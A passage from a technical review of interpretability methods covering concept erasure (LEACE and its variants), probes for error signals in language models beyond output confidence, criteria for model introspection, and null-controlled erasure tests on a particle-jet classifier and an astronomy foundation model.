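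Part of that 0.606 came from fitting LEACE on different patients. When the researchers fitted it on the same images they released, logistic regression scored 0.564 among images without a pneumothorax and 0.530 among those with one. The remaining leakage is unavoidable, by the argument above, but it is small here.

The study repeated the test on CelebA, a set of about 200,000 photographs of faces, with 85 pairs of attributes such as smiling and high cheekbones. It used four general-purpose image networks: CLIP, DINOv2, SigLIP and MAE. Average conditional AUROC after LEACE ranged from 0.860 for MAE to 0.900 for CLIP. These scores are higher than on the X-rays, but they are weaker evidence about linked labels because most of the pairs are only loosely correlated and a nonlinear probe scored almost the same without access to the other attribute. The high scores mainly show that LEACE doesn't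 stop nonlinear probes. For CLIP, logistic regression averaged 0.579 across all pairs and 0.619 for the most strongly linked third.

### Erasing within each diagnosis

The study's alternative, Task-Conditional LEACE (TC-LEACE), computes the covariance between the activations and the tube label separately for images with and without a pneumothorax, then deletes both covariance directions. This single linear edit removes at most two directions and can be applied to new images without their diagnosis. In the two-label example, the covariance with S at a fixed T points along (0, 1) for both values of T. Deleting that direction leaves T's coordinate untouched, and a probe for T still scores about 95%.

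The table gives AUROCs for RAD-DINO on new patients. The first two rows use the better of logistic regression and a small neural network.

| Variable decoded | Unedited | LEACE | TC-LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tube, all images | 0.934 | 0.804 | 0.857 |
| Tube, diagnosis held fixed | 0.870 | 0.771 | 0.767 |
| Tube, diagnosis held fixed, logistic regression | 0.822 | 0.606 | 0.624 |
| Pneumothorax, linear probe | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.865 |
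| Pneumothorax, nonlinear probe | 0.918 | 0.897 | 0.903 |
| Pneumothorax, images without a tube, linear probe | 0.886 | 0.808 | 0.854 |

Pneumothorax retention, measured with AUROC instead of accuracy, is 0.57 after LEACE and 0.90 after TC-LEACE. TC-LEACE removes about as much information about the tube within each diagnosis as LEACE does, but leaves most of the pneumothorax signal in place. Much of the loss under LEACE therefore came from the link between the labels, and the LEACE figure alone would overstate how much the pneumothorax signal depends on the tube. About 73% of the loss under LEACE came from comparing images that differ in both labels, mainly treated pneumothoraces against images with neither disease nor tube. A nonlinear probe lost little under either edit.

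An ordinary leakage check would wrongly rank LEACE above TC-LEACE. Over all images, the tube is easier to detect after TC-LEACE (0.857) than after LEACE (0.804), because TC-LEACE is designed to keep the information about the tube that can be inferred from the diagnosis.

DINOv2 and BiomedCLIP, a network trained on medical images and text, gave similar results on the X-rays. TC-LEACE cut the linear loss by about three quarters, though conditional AUROC rose by about 0.02. For the most strongly linked pairs in CelebA, it cut the loss from comparing images with different labels by about two thirds, but the reduction over all 85 pairs was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

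A more powerful eraser would not resolve the conflict. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) describes a method that aims to make the edited activation independent of the removed variable, so that even nonlinear probes could not recover it. But *Erasing the Wrong Thing* extends its argument to this case. If the labels are linked, an edited activation that is independent of the tube but still informative about the diagnosis must contain information about the tube once the diagnosis is known.

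### Balancing the labels

The simplest remedy is to sample the data so that the two labels are independent. With 25 examples in each row of the two-label table, the covariance with S points along (0, 1), so erasing S leaves T intact. Holsteg and colleagues balance only the test set, which is easier and at least prevents a probe from scoring well by exploiting the link between the labels.

Balancing can discard most of the data. Only 170 of the X-rays show a tube without a pneumothorax, so four equal groups would leave 680 images out of 19,237. Balancing is impossible in ADFTD, where no person appears under both labels. It also does not rule out conditional leakage. If an edited activation contains only the product of T and S, like ab in the earlier example, anyone who knows T can recover S exactly.

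### Testing within groups

A within-group test holds one label fixed and decodes the other, without deleting anything. Among X-rays without a tube, the linear probe for pneumothorax scores 0.886 on the unedited activations, so the presence of a tube can't explain that score. Kumar and colleagues similarly build a clean probe by training it only on examples with one value of the other label. They then compare it with an ordinary probe on examples where the usual link between the labels doesn't hold.

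These tests need enough examples of every combination of labels. In CANDID-PTX, each test set had only 34 images with a tube but no pneumothorax, and the validation sets had 1 to 9. Holding a coarse label fixed also doesn't control for finer differences, such as the position of the tube.

When a label can change, Lin and colleagues recommend recording each person in both states. A dementia diagnosis can't be switched on and off, so they conclude that activations alone can't separate it from the person's identity. Separating them requires other evidence, such as showing that the probe relies on a known physiological marker of the disease.

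### Conditional scores

Conditional scores use all the data but count only what a variable adds to the others. *ICON decomposition* (Rane, Simnacher and colleagues, 2026) divides the variance of a layer's activations among a list of concepts and the outcome the network predicts. When several concepts could explain the same variance, the method assigns that variance to the concept that contributes most.

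They tested it on a skin-cancer classifier trained without any images that had a microscope lens in view. They added the lens only to melanoma test images, and varied the share so that its correlation with melanoma ranged from 0.30 to 0.94. The classifier couldn't have learned to rely on the lens, yet a linear probe's score for the lens rose with the correlation, to as much as 12% of the total across all concepts. Their conditional score stayed below 1% in the last two layers.

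That is a clear improvement, but the rule for shared variance is a convention that can credit one concept with something two concepts contribute. The score also depends on which concepts are listed, and a share of variance can change with the choice of coordinates.

A conditional AUROC of 0.5 may mean that no signal remains, that the probe missed a remaining signal, or that averaging over groups hides one group where the probe succeeds. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* therefore recommends reporting the score for each group separately and including nonlinear probes.

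## Error signals in language models beyond output confidence

Researchers can train probes to predict from a language model's activations whether its answer is wrong. Errors can also be partly predicted from the model's output. The model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and mistakes are more common when the highest probability is low. A probe may only be detecting this output confidence, in which case it adds nothing for someone who can already see the probabilities.

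### Controlling for confidence

Carmichael (2026), in *Architecture Determines Observability in Transformers*, tested how much of a probe's signal remains once confidence is taken into account. The quantity to predict is the loss on each token, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. The procedure has four steps:

1. Run the model on Wikipedia text. For each token, record the activation at one layer, its norm (its length as a vector), the loss and the highest output probability.
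2. Fit a regression that predicts the loss from the highest probability and the norm. Label each token by whether its loss was higher than the regression predicted.
3. Train a linear probe to predict this label from the activation.
4. On new text, compute the partial correlation between the probe's score and the loss, controlling for the highest probability and the norm.

A partial correlation measures how closely two variables are related once each has lost the part that a control variable predicts. Carmichael converts all values to ranks, regresses the probe's score and the loss on the controls, and correlates what is left. With a single control z, the result is

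r(x, y | z) = (r_xy − r_xz r_yz) / √((1 − r_xz²)(1 − r_yz²))

where x is the probe's score, y is the loss and r_xy is their ordinary correlation. If confidence accounts for the whole link between score and loss, r_xy equals r_xz r_yz and the partial correlation is zero.

In the smallest GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, the ordinary correlation was 0.549. Controlling for the highest probability lowered it to 0.283, and also controlling for the norm lowered it to 0.282. A probe trained on shuffled labels scored 0.014, so the remaining correlation isn't noise. Across 13 models from six families, the two controls accounted for an average of 57.7% of the correlation.

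That percentage compares the ordinary and partial correlations and is not a share of information. If the loss were the sum of confidence and an unrelated part of equal variance, and the probe's output matched only the unrelated part, the ordinary correlation would be 0.71 and the partial correlation 1. The percentage attributed to the controls would then be negative.

The highest probability doesn't fully summarize the output, so Carmichael also controlled for the entropy of the output probabilities, which measures how widely they are spread. This lowered the correlation in GPT-2 further, to 0.196. A stricter control uses a small neural network to predict the loss from the last layer's activations, from which the model computes its output. Holding that prediction fixed as well lowered the correlation at the eighth of GPT-2's 12 layers from 0.290 to 0.099. In a larger model, Qwen 2.5 7B, making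 the control network eight times wider didn't reduce the remaining correlation. This makes it less likely that the output alone explains the correlation, though even the wider network may miss some information in the output.

### Where the signal nearly disappears

Pythia is a family of models that share a tokenizer and very similar training data. Six of the eight sizes had partial correlations between 0.21 and 0.38. The 410-million and 1.4-billion-parameter models, which both have 24 layers and 16 attention heads, had correlations of 0.105 and 0.106. A version of the 1.4-billion-parameter model trained on deduplicated text had a correlation of 0.100. Adding the last-layer control lowered these three correlations to 0.043, 0.003 and −0.012. No layer gave much higher correlations, and nonlinear probes improved the results only slightly.

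The 1.4-billion-parameter model had the signal early in training, with a partial correlation of 0.314 after 1,000 steps, but lost it while its predictions continued to improve. Carmichael concludes that the architecture determines whether training preserves the signal. The evidence is suggestive but thin. Among the eight Pythia sizes, two pairs have the same numbers of layers and heads, so the two lowest scores would fall on one of these pairs by chance 7% of the time (2 of the 28 possible pairs). Architecture is also not enough by itself, since Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B have the same number of layers and heads and the same width, but scored 0.093 and 0.313.

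Even where the signal exists, it may have little practical use. Carmichael let the probe and output confidence each flag 20% of cases, then counted the errors that only the probe flagged. For GPT-2, these were 14.4% of all errors, but random flags would have found 13.0%. For Qwen 2.5 7B on medical exam questions, they were 13.4%. The model got 40% of the questions wrong, so confidence could catch at most half of the errors, and at least a fifth if it did no worse than chance. Random flags would therefore have found between 10% and 16%, a range that includes the probe's result. On a test of common misconceptions, the probes were close to chance at picking out wrong answers among those the models gave with high confidence.

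A probe's signal can also contain information beyond output confidence without predicting wrong answers. In *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026) gave language models arithmetic problems in which an earlier step contained a false result. Probes distinguished these corrupted contexts from clean ones with an AUROC above 0.98, while the reported measures of output uncertainty reached at most 0.70. The probes detected errors in the text the model received, but among the corrupted problems they were near chance at predicting which final answers would be wrong.

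### Controls other than confidence

In *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) trained probes on Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters working through hard maths problems. The probes predicted whether the final answer was correct with an AUROC of 0.814 for the smaller model and 0.809 for the larger. These fell to 0.729 and 0.722 when they regressed five variables out of the probes' scores: the length of the reasoning, the problem's difficulty and source, the length of the answer and whether it was a number. None of these variables is output confidence, so the result doesn't show whether the probes' scores contain information that output confidence doesn't.

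A classifier that used only 11 features of the written reasoning, such as how often the model checked or went back on earlier work, reached 0.778 and 0.773. Subhnil and colleagues had decided in advance to credit a probe with using information in the activations only if it beat the best such baseline by 0.05. The probe beat it by less than 0.04.

Adding the probe's score to the text features raised the AUROC by between 0.034 and 0.041, so the probe adds some information, but most of what it predicts is also predictable from the text. The figures of 0.73 and 0.78 don't contradict this, because the first is for a score with five variables removed and the second is for a complete classifier with different inputs.

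### Conditional probing

Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional Probing*, turn this kind of comparison into a general method. They train one probe on a baseline B together with the activation h, and another on B together with a vector of zeros in place of h. The result is

gain = performance([B; h]) − performance([B; 0])

Both probes receive B, so information in h that only repeats B does not increase the gain. If performance is measured as negative cross-entropy, the gain estimates how much information h adds that the chosen type of probe can use. In a test of an error signal, B would be the output confidence or, better, the full set of output probabilities.

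The simpler practice is to train separate probes on h and on B and subtract their scores. If h and B predict errors equally well but from unrelated evidence, the difference is zero even though combining them would predict errors much better, an improvement that conditional probing detects.

The gain also depends on the type of probe. Suppose that in the earlier example h = (a, b, ab), the target is the match variable ab and the baseline is a and b. A linear probe can't compute ab from the baseline, so adding h gives a gain of one full bit, but a nonlinear probe can multiply a by b, so its gain is zero. A nonlinear probe's gain would also be zero for Wu and Xiao's agents if the baseline were the intended token and the token that went out, whatever the agent's state contains.

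| Method | What it holds fixed | What it assumes | What a positive result supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial correlation | The measured values of the simpler variable | The measure captures the variable, whose effects are linear in values or ranks | The probe's score and the target are related beyond the simpler variable |
| Conditional probing | The baseline, which both probes receive | The probes can make full use of the baseline | The activation adds usable information about the target |
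| Nullspace projection | No values; it deletes directions from the activation | The deleted directions carry all of the simpler variable | A probe can read the target from the remaining directions |

Partial correlation and conditional probing test whether the representation still predicts the target once the simpler variable is known. Nullspace projection tests whether the target can be decoded from directions other than those that encode the simpler variable. None of the three methods can show whether the network computes the target from the simpler variable, or whether either can be changed without changing the other.

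The methods sometimes give the same result. Regressing the true value of S out of each coordinate of the earlier activation (S+N, N), as a partial correlation does with its variables, leaves (N, N). LEACE also produces (N, N) because a linear probe recovers S exactly from this activation. If the probe recovered S only roughly, LEACE would subtract an estimate of S, while the regression would still subtract the true value. When labels are linked, conditional probing has the advantage of measuring conditional leakage directly, using the target as the baseline and predicting the removed variable.

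### What an imperfect control leaves behind

If any of the three methods captures the simpler variable imperfectly, the part it misses can look like a separate signal. *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think* (Westfall and Yarkoni, 2016) examines this problem in psychology and related fields, where researchers often control for a measured variable and then draw a conclusion about the underlying construct as if the measurement were perfect.

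Suppose a probe's score and the loss each have a correlation of 0.8 with the model's true confidence and are otherwise unrelated. Their ordinary correlation is 0.8 × 0.8, or 0.64, and controlling for true confidence would reduce it to zero. Now suppose the available measure of confidence has a reliability of 0.8, meaning that 80% of its variance reflects true confidence and the rest is noise. The partial correlation is then

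0.64 × (1 − 0.8) / (1 − 0.64 × 0.8) ≈ 0.26

This apparent, sizable independent signal comes entirely from noise in the control. More data makes the mistake worse, because the estimate stays near 0.26 while its margin of error shrinks. Westfall and Yarkoni found that the rate of false positives could approach 100% when samples were large and reliability was moderate. Carmichael's results for GPT-2 varied by only 0.001 between probes trained from different random seeds, but that precision does not rule out this kind of error.

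A PLOS blog post on the paper describes a useful check: calculating how reliable the control would have to be for the conclusion to hold. If GPT-2's probe score and loss were equally correlated with some underlying confidence and had no other connection, a control with a reliability of about 0.68 would turn a correlation of 0.549 into a partial correlation of 0.282. Carmichael calculates the highest probability exactly, so it contains no noise in the usual sense, but it is an imperfect stand-in for everything the output reveals, as the further fall to 0.196 with entropy shows. The last-layer control is stronger evidence because it leaves less room for an imperfect control to explain the remaining correlation.

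In a nullspace test, the probe for the removed variable serves as the control, and a small error in its direction can leave much of that variable decodable. Let h = (S, N), where S is the removed variable with a standard deviation of 1 and N is unrelated activity with a standard deviation of 0.1. Suppose the probe's direction is 10° away from the first coordinate. Its score still has a correlation of 0.9998 with S, so the probe looks flawless. Removing its direction leaves one coordinate, where S contributes a standard deviation of 0.17 and N contributes 0.10. A refitted probe can rescale that coordinate and recover 76% of the variance of S.

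A target that is only a noisy copy of S, correlated with it at 0.8, would then still correlate at 0.70 with the edited activation. Using the same probe's score as a statistical control would work much better, leaving a partial correlation of only about 0.02 between S and the target.

High accuracy in the first-order probe therefore does not guarantee a complete projection, and low accuracy gives more reason to suspect that some first-order content remains. The probe that Wu and Xiao used to remove token identity from their agents' states scored 0.747, so its projection may have left some of this content behind. The leakage score helps to estimate how much. In the example, the target's expected correlation from leakage alone is 0.87 × 0.8, or about 0.70, so only a higher result would suggest a separate signal.

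### "Not contained in" and "independent of"

Even perfect removal of the simpler content supports a weaker claim than independence. In *Persona Following Is Not Selective Control* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), for example, a language model told that a user was risk-seeking also made bolder choices for that user on unrelated matters, such as the colour of a phone case.

They looked for the source of this effect in models that rated options on a seven-point scale. They used personas that differ in style and never mention risk to find a four-dimensional "markedness" subspace, which separates bold from plain preferences. In the later layers, they replaced the part of the activation inside this subspace with the corresponding part from a run without a persona. This removed the whole effect on unrelated ratings, while the same replacement in random subspaces removed almost none of it.

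The markedness subspace might have contained only the directions in which the model commits to an answer, so Ren and colleagues built an answer subspace from the output weights for the numbers 1 to 7. They compared two erasures in the four models that passed all the control checks. A score of 1 means the persona's effect is gone, and a score above 1 means the ratings moved past the no-persona level.

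- Erasing the markedness subspace after projecting the answer subspace out of it scored between 1.07 and 1.15.
- Erasing the answer subspace alone scored between 0.84 and 1.00.

The first result shows that the markedness subspace is not contained in the answer subspace, since removing only the part outside the answer subspace is enough to eliminate the effect. Because of the second result, they rejected the stronger claim that the effect is independent of answer commitment. Removing either set of directions stops the effect, as one would expect if markedness influences the rating through the answer directions.

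Almost any signal that affects the rating would fail this test, because the model computes its rating from the answer directions and the erasure continued through the last layer. The independence claim therefore had little chance of passing. The result is a better reason not to claim independence than it is evidence of how the model arrives at the rating.

High retention after a nullspace projection supports only the "not contained" claim. Carmichael's last-layer control has the same limit. A middle layer may contain information about errors that the control network can't recover from the last layer, but the model could still have computed that information from the same evidence it used to compute its confidence.

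### What introspection would require

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) argue in *Can LLMs Introspect?* that signals about a model's own state, which some researchers take as evidence of introspection, are far from enough to establish it. They define introspection as a second-order process, a computation whose input is a representation of another computation in the same system. It must also be dissociable from first-order processing, so that either can fail while the other still works.

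A minimum requirement is privileged access, meaning that the report depends on something in the activations that an observer can't recover from the input alone. Singh and colleagues found that some well-known evidence doesn't meet this requirement. In one experiment, models learned from examples to predict labels that researchers had derived from the models' own activations. Simple probes given only the input embeddings, before any layer had processed them, predicted the labels about as well.

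In another test, by Singh and colleagues, models had to detect whether a researcher had added a concept's direction to their activations. Two of the larger models could often do this. But when the options also included a prompt that pushed the model towards a concept, no model could reliably distinguish the two kinds of interference. The models that detected the added direction may only have detected that something was unusual.

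Privileged access would still not be enough to show introspection. A language model computes everything it does from its activations, including whether a film review is positive, and people don't usually call that introspection on its representation of sentiment. A label that depends on activations can look like introspection to an outside observer who can't see them, but the model may produce it in the same way as any other answer. An error signal that remains after every control for confidence doesn't establish introspection either, and the model may not use it at all.

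Singh and colleagues use human studies to illustrate the kind of evidence needed to show introspection. Two people can be equally accurate at a task while differing in how well their confidence tracks their accuracy, and disrupting parts of the prefrontal cortex can impair confidence judgements without impairing performance. Singh and colleagues argue that behaviour alone can't establish a similar separation in a language model, because the claim that a model introspects is a claim about its mechanism. Researchers would have to find separable circuits, or intervene on the supposed second-order representation and disrupt only the reports that depend on it.

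Researchers can test an error signal by damaging the component that carries it. The model's answers should stay as accurate as before, but its stated confidence should no longer distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Its reports about other things should remain intact, or the damage may only have impaired its ability to report. The evidence would be stronger if damaging the circuits that produce the answers caused more mistakes and the model's confidence fell on the answers it now got wrong.

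Singh and colleagues describe work by Macar and others on Gemma 3 27B as a first step. Macar and others found a circuit that detects anomalies and a vector that increased the model's reports of added concepts by about 75% while leaving the underlying computation largely intact. This separates the report from the signal behind it, but that signal may still be first-order detection of something unusual.

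## Physics and astronomy models tested with null controls

Two studies from November 2026, one in particle physics and one in astronomy, add controls that can detect when an erasure is incomplete or causes damage unrelated to the removed variable.

### Erasing known measurements from a jet classifier

Collisions at the Large Hadron Collider produce heavy particles, such as top quarks and Higgs bosons, that decay into narrow sprays of lighter particles called jets. A jet classifier uses the particles in a jet to infer what produced it.

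In *What does the Particle Transformer know about QCD?*, Neeraj and Sarkar (2026) studied a network that sorts simulated jets into ten equally common classes with an accuracy of 0.746. Physicists tell jets apart by measures such as a jet's mass and its number of particles, and Neeraj and Sarkar wanted to know which of these the network uses. They applied LEACE to the 128-number vector that the network computes for each jet just before its final normalisation step and linear layer, then let the network classify the edited vectors.

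LEACE removes covariance with the label it is given. If that label is the jet's mass as a number, a signal for "the mass is close to that of a W boson" can survive, because jets near the W mass and jets far from it can have the same average mass. Neeraj and Sarkar therefore split each single measure into 20 bins and treated the bins as classes, so LEACE removes up to 19 directions.

Four rules decide whether a result counts:

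- Erasing the true class must destroy the network's accuracy. It fell to 0.094, where chance is 0.10.
- Erasing the jet's angle around the beam, or its angle along the beam, must cost no more than a random erasure. The network's inputs don't depend on the first, and the second should not matter for the class.
- A new linear probe, tested on jets that played no part in fitting the eraser, must score at most 0.02 above chance for binned measures, or reach an R² of at most 0.02 for continuous ones.
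- The loss of accuracy must stand out from the losses caused by 999 random "null" erasers of the same rank, after correction for testing nine concepts.

The null erasers are a stronger control than uniformly random directions, which mostly miss the few directions that reach the classifier. In a related test on this network, comparing against uniformly random directions made 9% to 63% of ordinary features look significant, instead of the intended 5%. Neeraj and Sarkar therefore drew the null erasers according to how much the jets vary along each direction. These erasers lowered the network's accuracy by 3 to 5 points for the nine concepts.

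| Erased measure | Directions | Accuracy loss | Mean loss, null erasers | New probe (limit) | Complete? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All known measures | 17 | 0.333 | 0.047 | R² −0.002 (0.020) | Yes |
| Energy Flow Polynomials (101 measures of how energy is spread) | 11 | 0.252 | 0.028 | R² −0.002 (0.020) | Yes |
| Two cores rather than one (τ₂₁) | 19 | 0.170 | 0.054 | 0.065 (0.071) | Yes |
| Number of particles | 19 | 0.144 | 0.053 | 0.079 (0.084) | Yes |
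| Three cores rather than two (τ₃₂) | 19 | 0.123 | 0.054 | 0.063 (0.072) | Yes |
| Mass | 19 | 0.268 | 0.053 | 0.099 (0.072) | No |
| Mass without faint outer particles | 19 | 0.243 | 0.053 | 0.100 (0.072) | No |
| Width | 19 | 0.213 | 0.053 | 0.079 (0.072) | No |
| Unevenness of momentum (p_T D) | 19 | 0.123 | 0.054 | 0.077 (0.072) | No |

All nine erasures did more damage than any of their 999 null erasers, but Neeraj and Sarkar base their claims only on the five complete ones. This is stricter than their question requires, since a partial erasure of mass should, if anything, understate how much the network relies on mass. Requiring complete erasure matters more for a retention score, which leftover content can inflate. They also found evidence that the network relies on mass by removing groups of learned features that track it.

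Some of the four failures may come from how the rule measures completeness. After the true class was erased, a new probe still identified it 17.3% of the time, which would have exceeded the 12% limit if the rule had applied to controls. LEACE's guarantee does not cover accuracy, and with many equally common classes, even tiny weights can change a probe's answer. A limit on the probe's loss would distinguish this effect from linear information that erasure failed to remove.

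At an earlier layer, the control for the beam angle kept at least eight of the nine concepts from passing. Erasing the angle there worsened the result by 0.070, more than any of the 999 null erasers did, although a linear probe could not detect the angle in the activations. Neeraj and Sarkar could not explain this and made no claims for that layer.

*What Do EEG Foundation Models Capture from Human Brain Signals?* (2026) made less use of its controls. It tested 63 standard EEG features in three networks and five tasks, and concluded that the network uses the feature in 648 of the 945 combinations. A combination counted if a probe could read the feature before erasure and erasing it caused a significant loss, larger than the loss from erasing a random subspace. The study also refitted a probe after each erasure and tried shuffled labels and random noise as targets, but it did not use the refitted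 probe's score to decide which combinations counted. Some of the 648 erasures may therefore have left the feature readable.

### Why the remaining accuracy is only a bound

The Particle Transformer's accuracy was still 0.413 after all known measures were erased, and averaged 0.699 after null erasures. On a scale where chance is 0% and the original accuracy is 100%, these are 48% and 93%. These percentages resemble retention scores, but they measure the performance of the network's own fixed output layer rather than a new probe.

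Neeraj and Sarkar treat 0.413 as an upper bound on what the network achieves with information beyond the known measures. They erased the combined set as plain numbers, without bins, so mass windows and other nonlinear traces could survive and raise the score. Erasing the set reduced the network's recognition of W, Z and two kinds of Higgs jets no more than null erasers did, as one would expect if the network still had a mass window. They caution that this pattern does not test that explanation, because fewer correct answers in one class can mean more in another.

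The bound is not strict, because erasure can also remove too much. The known measures and the network's other information both correlate with the jet's class, so LEACE will delete some of that other information, as it did with the linked labels in the X-rays.

Training a small network on the known measures alone gives another estimate of what the Particle Transformer gains from other information, and it doesn't require editing the model. Neeraj and Sarkar's small network reached 0.600, which is 0.146 lower than the Particle Transformer. This gap probably overestimates the gain because the small network was still improving with more data.

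They also repeated the erasures on a version of the Particle Transformer that receives each particle's type and track, and the same five concepts passed. Erasing all the known measures lowered this version's accuracy from 0.860 to 0.559, which is consistent with it having more information beyond those measures.

### Erasing a galaxy's size

In *A Mechanistic Interpretability Study of an Astronomy Foundation Model*, Zhang, Bietti and colleagues (2026) examined AION-1, a network trained on more than 200 million astronomical observations. They used it to predict redshift, the stretching of a galaxy's light by cosmic expansion, which indicates the galaxy's distance. Images improve the prediction, especially for dusty galaxies and those that look large or faint.

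They measured spatial extent by how much of a galaxy's light falls outside a small central aperture. They then used LEACE to remove one direction for spatial extent from the output of the first of 12 blocks, and ran the remaining blocks on the edited activations. As a control, they fitted LEACE again with the same labels shuffled. The table gives the R² of new linear probes.

| Point in the network | Extent, unedited | Extent, erased | Redshift, unedited | Redshift, erased | Redshift, control |
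|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output of block 1 | 0.903 | 0.000 | 0.820 | 0.715 | 0.819 |
| After block 2's attention | 0.912 | 0.909 | 0.823 | 0.817 | 0.823 |
| End of the encoder | 0.936 | 0.913 | 0.918 | 0.865 | 0.908 |

The baseline for R² is zero, so retention is R² after the edit divided by R² before it. At the end of the encoder, retention is 0.865/0.918, or 94%, after erasing spatial extent, and 0.908/0.918, or 99%, after the control edit. About 5 of the 6 points lost are therefore specific to spatial extent, since the control edit also lowers retention by about 1 point.

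At the stage where redshift retains 94%, a probe can again read the removed variable, spatial extent, with an R² of 0.913, so the 94% is not evidence that redshift is independent of spatial extent. The output of block 1 gives a fairer retention score because linear leakage is zero there. Redshift retains 87% at that output, compared with 99.9% for the control.

The loss in redshift decoding falls from 0.105 right after the edit to 0.054 at the end of the network because later layers recover information that the first probe could not use. Each galaxy enters the network as 585 tokens, and LEACE guarantees only that their average has no covariance with spatial extent. The individual tokens still differ, and attention weights them by their content, so it can produce a new average from which both spatial extent and redshift can be decoded. Zhang and colleagues leave open whether the network rebuilds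 the deleted representation or forms a different one.

The loss in redshift's R² falls to 0.006 after the next attention step, then grows again to 0.054 by the end of the network. Between those two points, R² rises by 0.095 in the unedited network but by only 0.048 in the edited one. The later blocks evidently extract less from the rebuilt activations, perhaps because they depend on spatial extent being encoded in its original form.

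The control uses a single shuffle. The covariance between activations and shuffled labels is random noise, and it tends to lie along the directions in which the activations vary most. A shuffled-label eraser is therefore much like one of the 999 null erasers in the jet study. Zhang and colleagues report a loss of 0.043 beyond the control, with a 95% interval of 0.040 to 0.047. That interval reflects only the choice of galaxies and not the variation between shuffles, which could matter for an effect this size.

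In another test, they examined an attention head in the first block that provides most of the benefit from images, especially for dusty galaxies, and so might carry information about dust. Erasing dust from the head's output reduced a probe's R² from 0.264 to 0.014, but the redshift predictions for the dustiest fifth of galaxies got no worse than with shuffled labels. As a positive control, they erased the change that images make to each predicted redshift, and the predictions' R² fell by 0.019 more than in the control with shuffled labels. This shows that such edits can affect the predictions, so the dust result is less likely to mean only that the edits are too weak.

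None of these controls shows how a network computed a variable. The earlier example h = (a, b, ab) would also pass the completeness rule.

### What linear erasure leaves behind

Suppose two equally common classes have activations (x, y), where both coordinates are normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. The correlation between x and y is 0.9 in class A and −0.9 in class B. The class means are equal, so LEACE returns the activations unchanged. Logistic regression learns weights of zero, and any linear score ranks a random member of A above a random member of B exactly half the time. But the product xy averages 0.9 in A and −0.9 in B, so a quadratic probe that predicts A whenever xy is positive is right 86% of the time.

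A completeness rule based on a linear probe's R² or loss would accept this erasure, even though it erased nothing. Binning removes the covariance between the activation and nonlinear functions of a measure, such as a mass window, but a nonlinear function of the activation can still reveal the measure. This matters less for the jet vector than for AION-1, because the network after the jet vector is almost linear, whereas 11 more blocks follow the edit in AION-1.

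Ordinary training can also leave a signal that only nonlinear probes detect. In *Hidden, Not Deleted*, Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri (2026) built small networks that compress 16 independent features into four numbers and reconstruct the features from those numbers. They trained the networks to suppress one feature's output, then continued training on the other outputs alone. A linear probe of the four numbers could then barely detect the suppressed feature, with an AUROC of 0.51, but boosted decision trees reached 0.72. Adding noise only a tenth the size of the original activations lowered the trees' AUROC to 0.51 too.

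### Nonlinear erasers

Ravfogel, Vargas and colleagues tried to block nonlinear probes in *Adversarial Concept Erasure in Kernel Space* (2022). A kernel method behaves as if the activation had extra coordinates for products and other nonlinear functions of the original ones. A quadratic probe is linear in these coordinates, so linear erasure in them can block it. This worked against the kind of probe it targeted but did not transfer to other nonlinear probes.

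Three years later, *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) still called the task "largely an open problem". Its method learns a projection that makes the whole distribution of activations similar across classes, rather than only the means. Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026), in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, gradually remove nonlinear dependence and track how much useful information is lost. They found that erasure preserves more of this information in more capable models, whose representations separate the attributes better.

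*Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* trains an encoder to turn each activation into a code, and a decoder to reconstruct the activation from the code and the removed label. Training penalises reconstruction errors and statistical dependence between the code and the label. If reconstruction is perfect and the dependence is zero, the code provably keeps everything except the label. The proof assumes that the rest of the activation's content is independent of the label, but gender and profession are not independent in the biographies. Training also may not reach perfect reconstruction and zero dependence.

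The method nevertheless did well on BERT's representations of those biographies. With gender accuracy reduced to about 56%, close to chance, a new classifier still identified the profession about 74% of the time. At the same level of gender accuracy, profession accuracy after Obliviator was 56%, or 61% when Obliviator also received the profession labels. A low retention score after nonlinear erasure may therefore result from an eraser that removes more information than necessary, rather than from a dependence between the variables.

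Nonlinear erasers can also make a variable linearly readable when it wasn't before. Suppose the activation is (a, b), where a and b are independent and each is equally likely to be +1 or −1. No linear probe can read the match variable ab from it. To remove a, the encoder must produce a code that is independent of a and lets a decoder recover b when given a. The code b meets both conditions, but so does ab, because multiplying ab by a gives b. If training produces the code ab, a linear probe can read the match variable perfectly from the edited activation. A projection can't cause this error, since any linear probe of a projected activation is also a linear probe of the original.

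### Completeness and selectivity

Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, score an edit on two scales from 0 to 1. Completeness measures how thoroughly it changes the property it targets, and selectivity measures how little it changes other properties. Separately trained validation probes provide the probabilities for both. When the aim is to remove a property with k values,

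completeness = 1 − (k / (k − 1)) · d

where d is the total variation distance, half the sum of the absolute differences, between the probe's probabilities after the edit and equal probabilities. If a probe still gives "singular" a probability of 0.9 and "plural" 0.1, then d = 0.4 and completeness is 0.2. Selectivity is one minus the rescaled change in a probe's probabilities for some other property. Reliability is the harmonic mean of the two scores, 2CS/(C + S), which is low if either score is low.

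They tested edits to BERT on sentences such as "the boy with the keys [verb] the door". The target property was whether the subject, "boy", is singular, and the other property was whether the nearby noun, "keys", is singular. The table shows each method's scores in the last layer at that method's most reliable setting.

| Edit | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| INLP, which deletes the property | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
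| RLACE, another linear removal method | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.43 |
| AlterRep, which switches the property's value | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| Three nonlinear methods that switch the value | 0.73–0.89 | 0.37–0.40 | 0.51–0.55 |

INLP and AlterRep use the same classifiers, but INLP removes the classifiers' directions from the activation, while AlterRep moves the activation to the other side of their boundaries. Canby and colleagues conclude that removing information may not be an effective way to study what a network uses. The more reliable edits tended to have larger effects on BERT's choice of verb, although no method was reliable at every layer.

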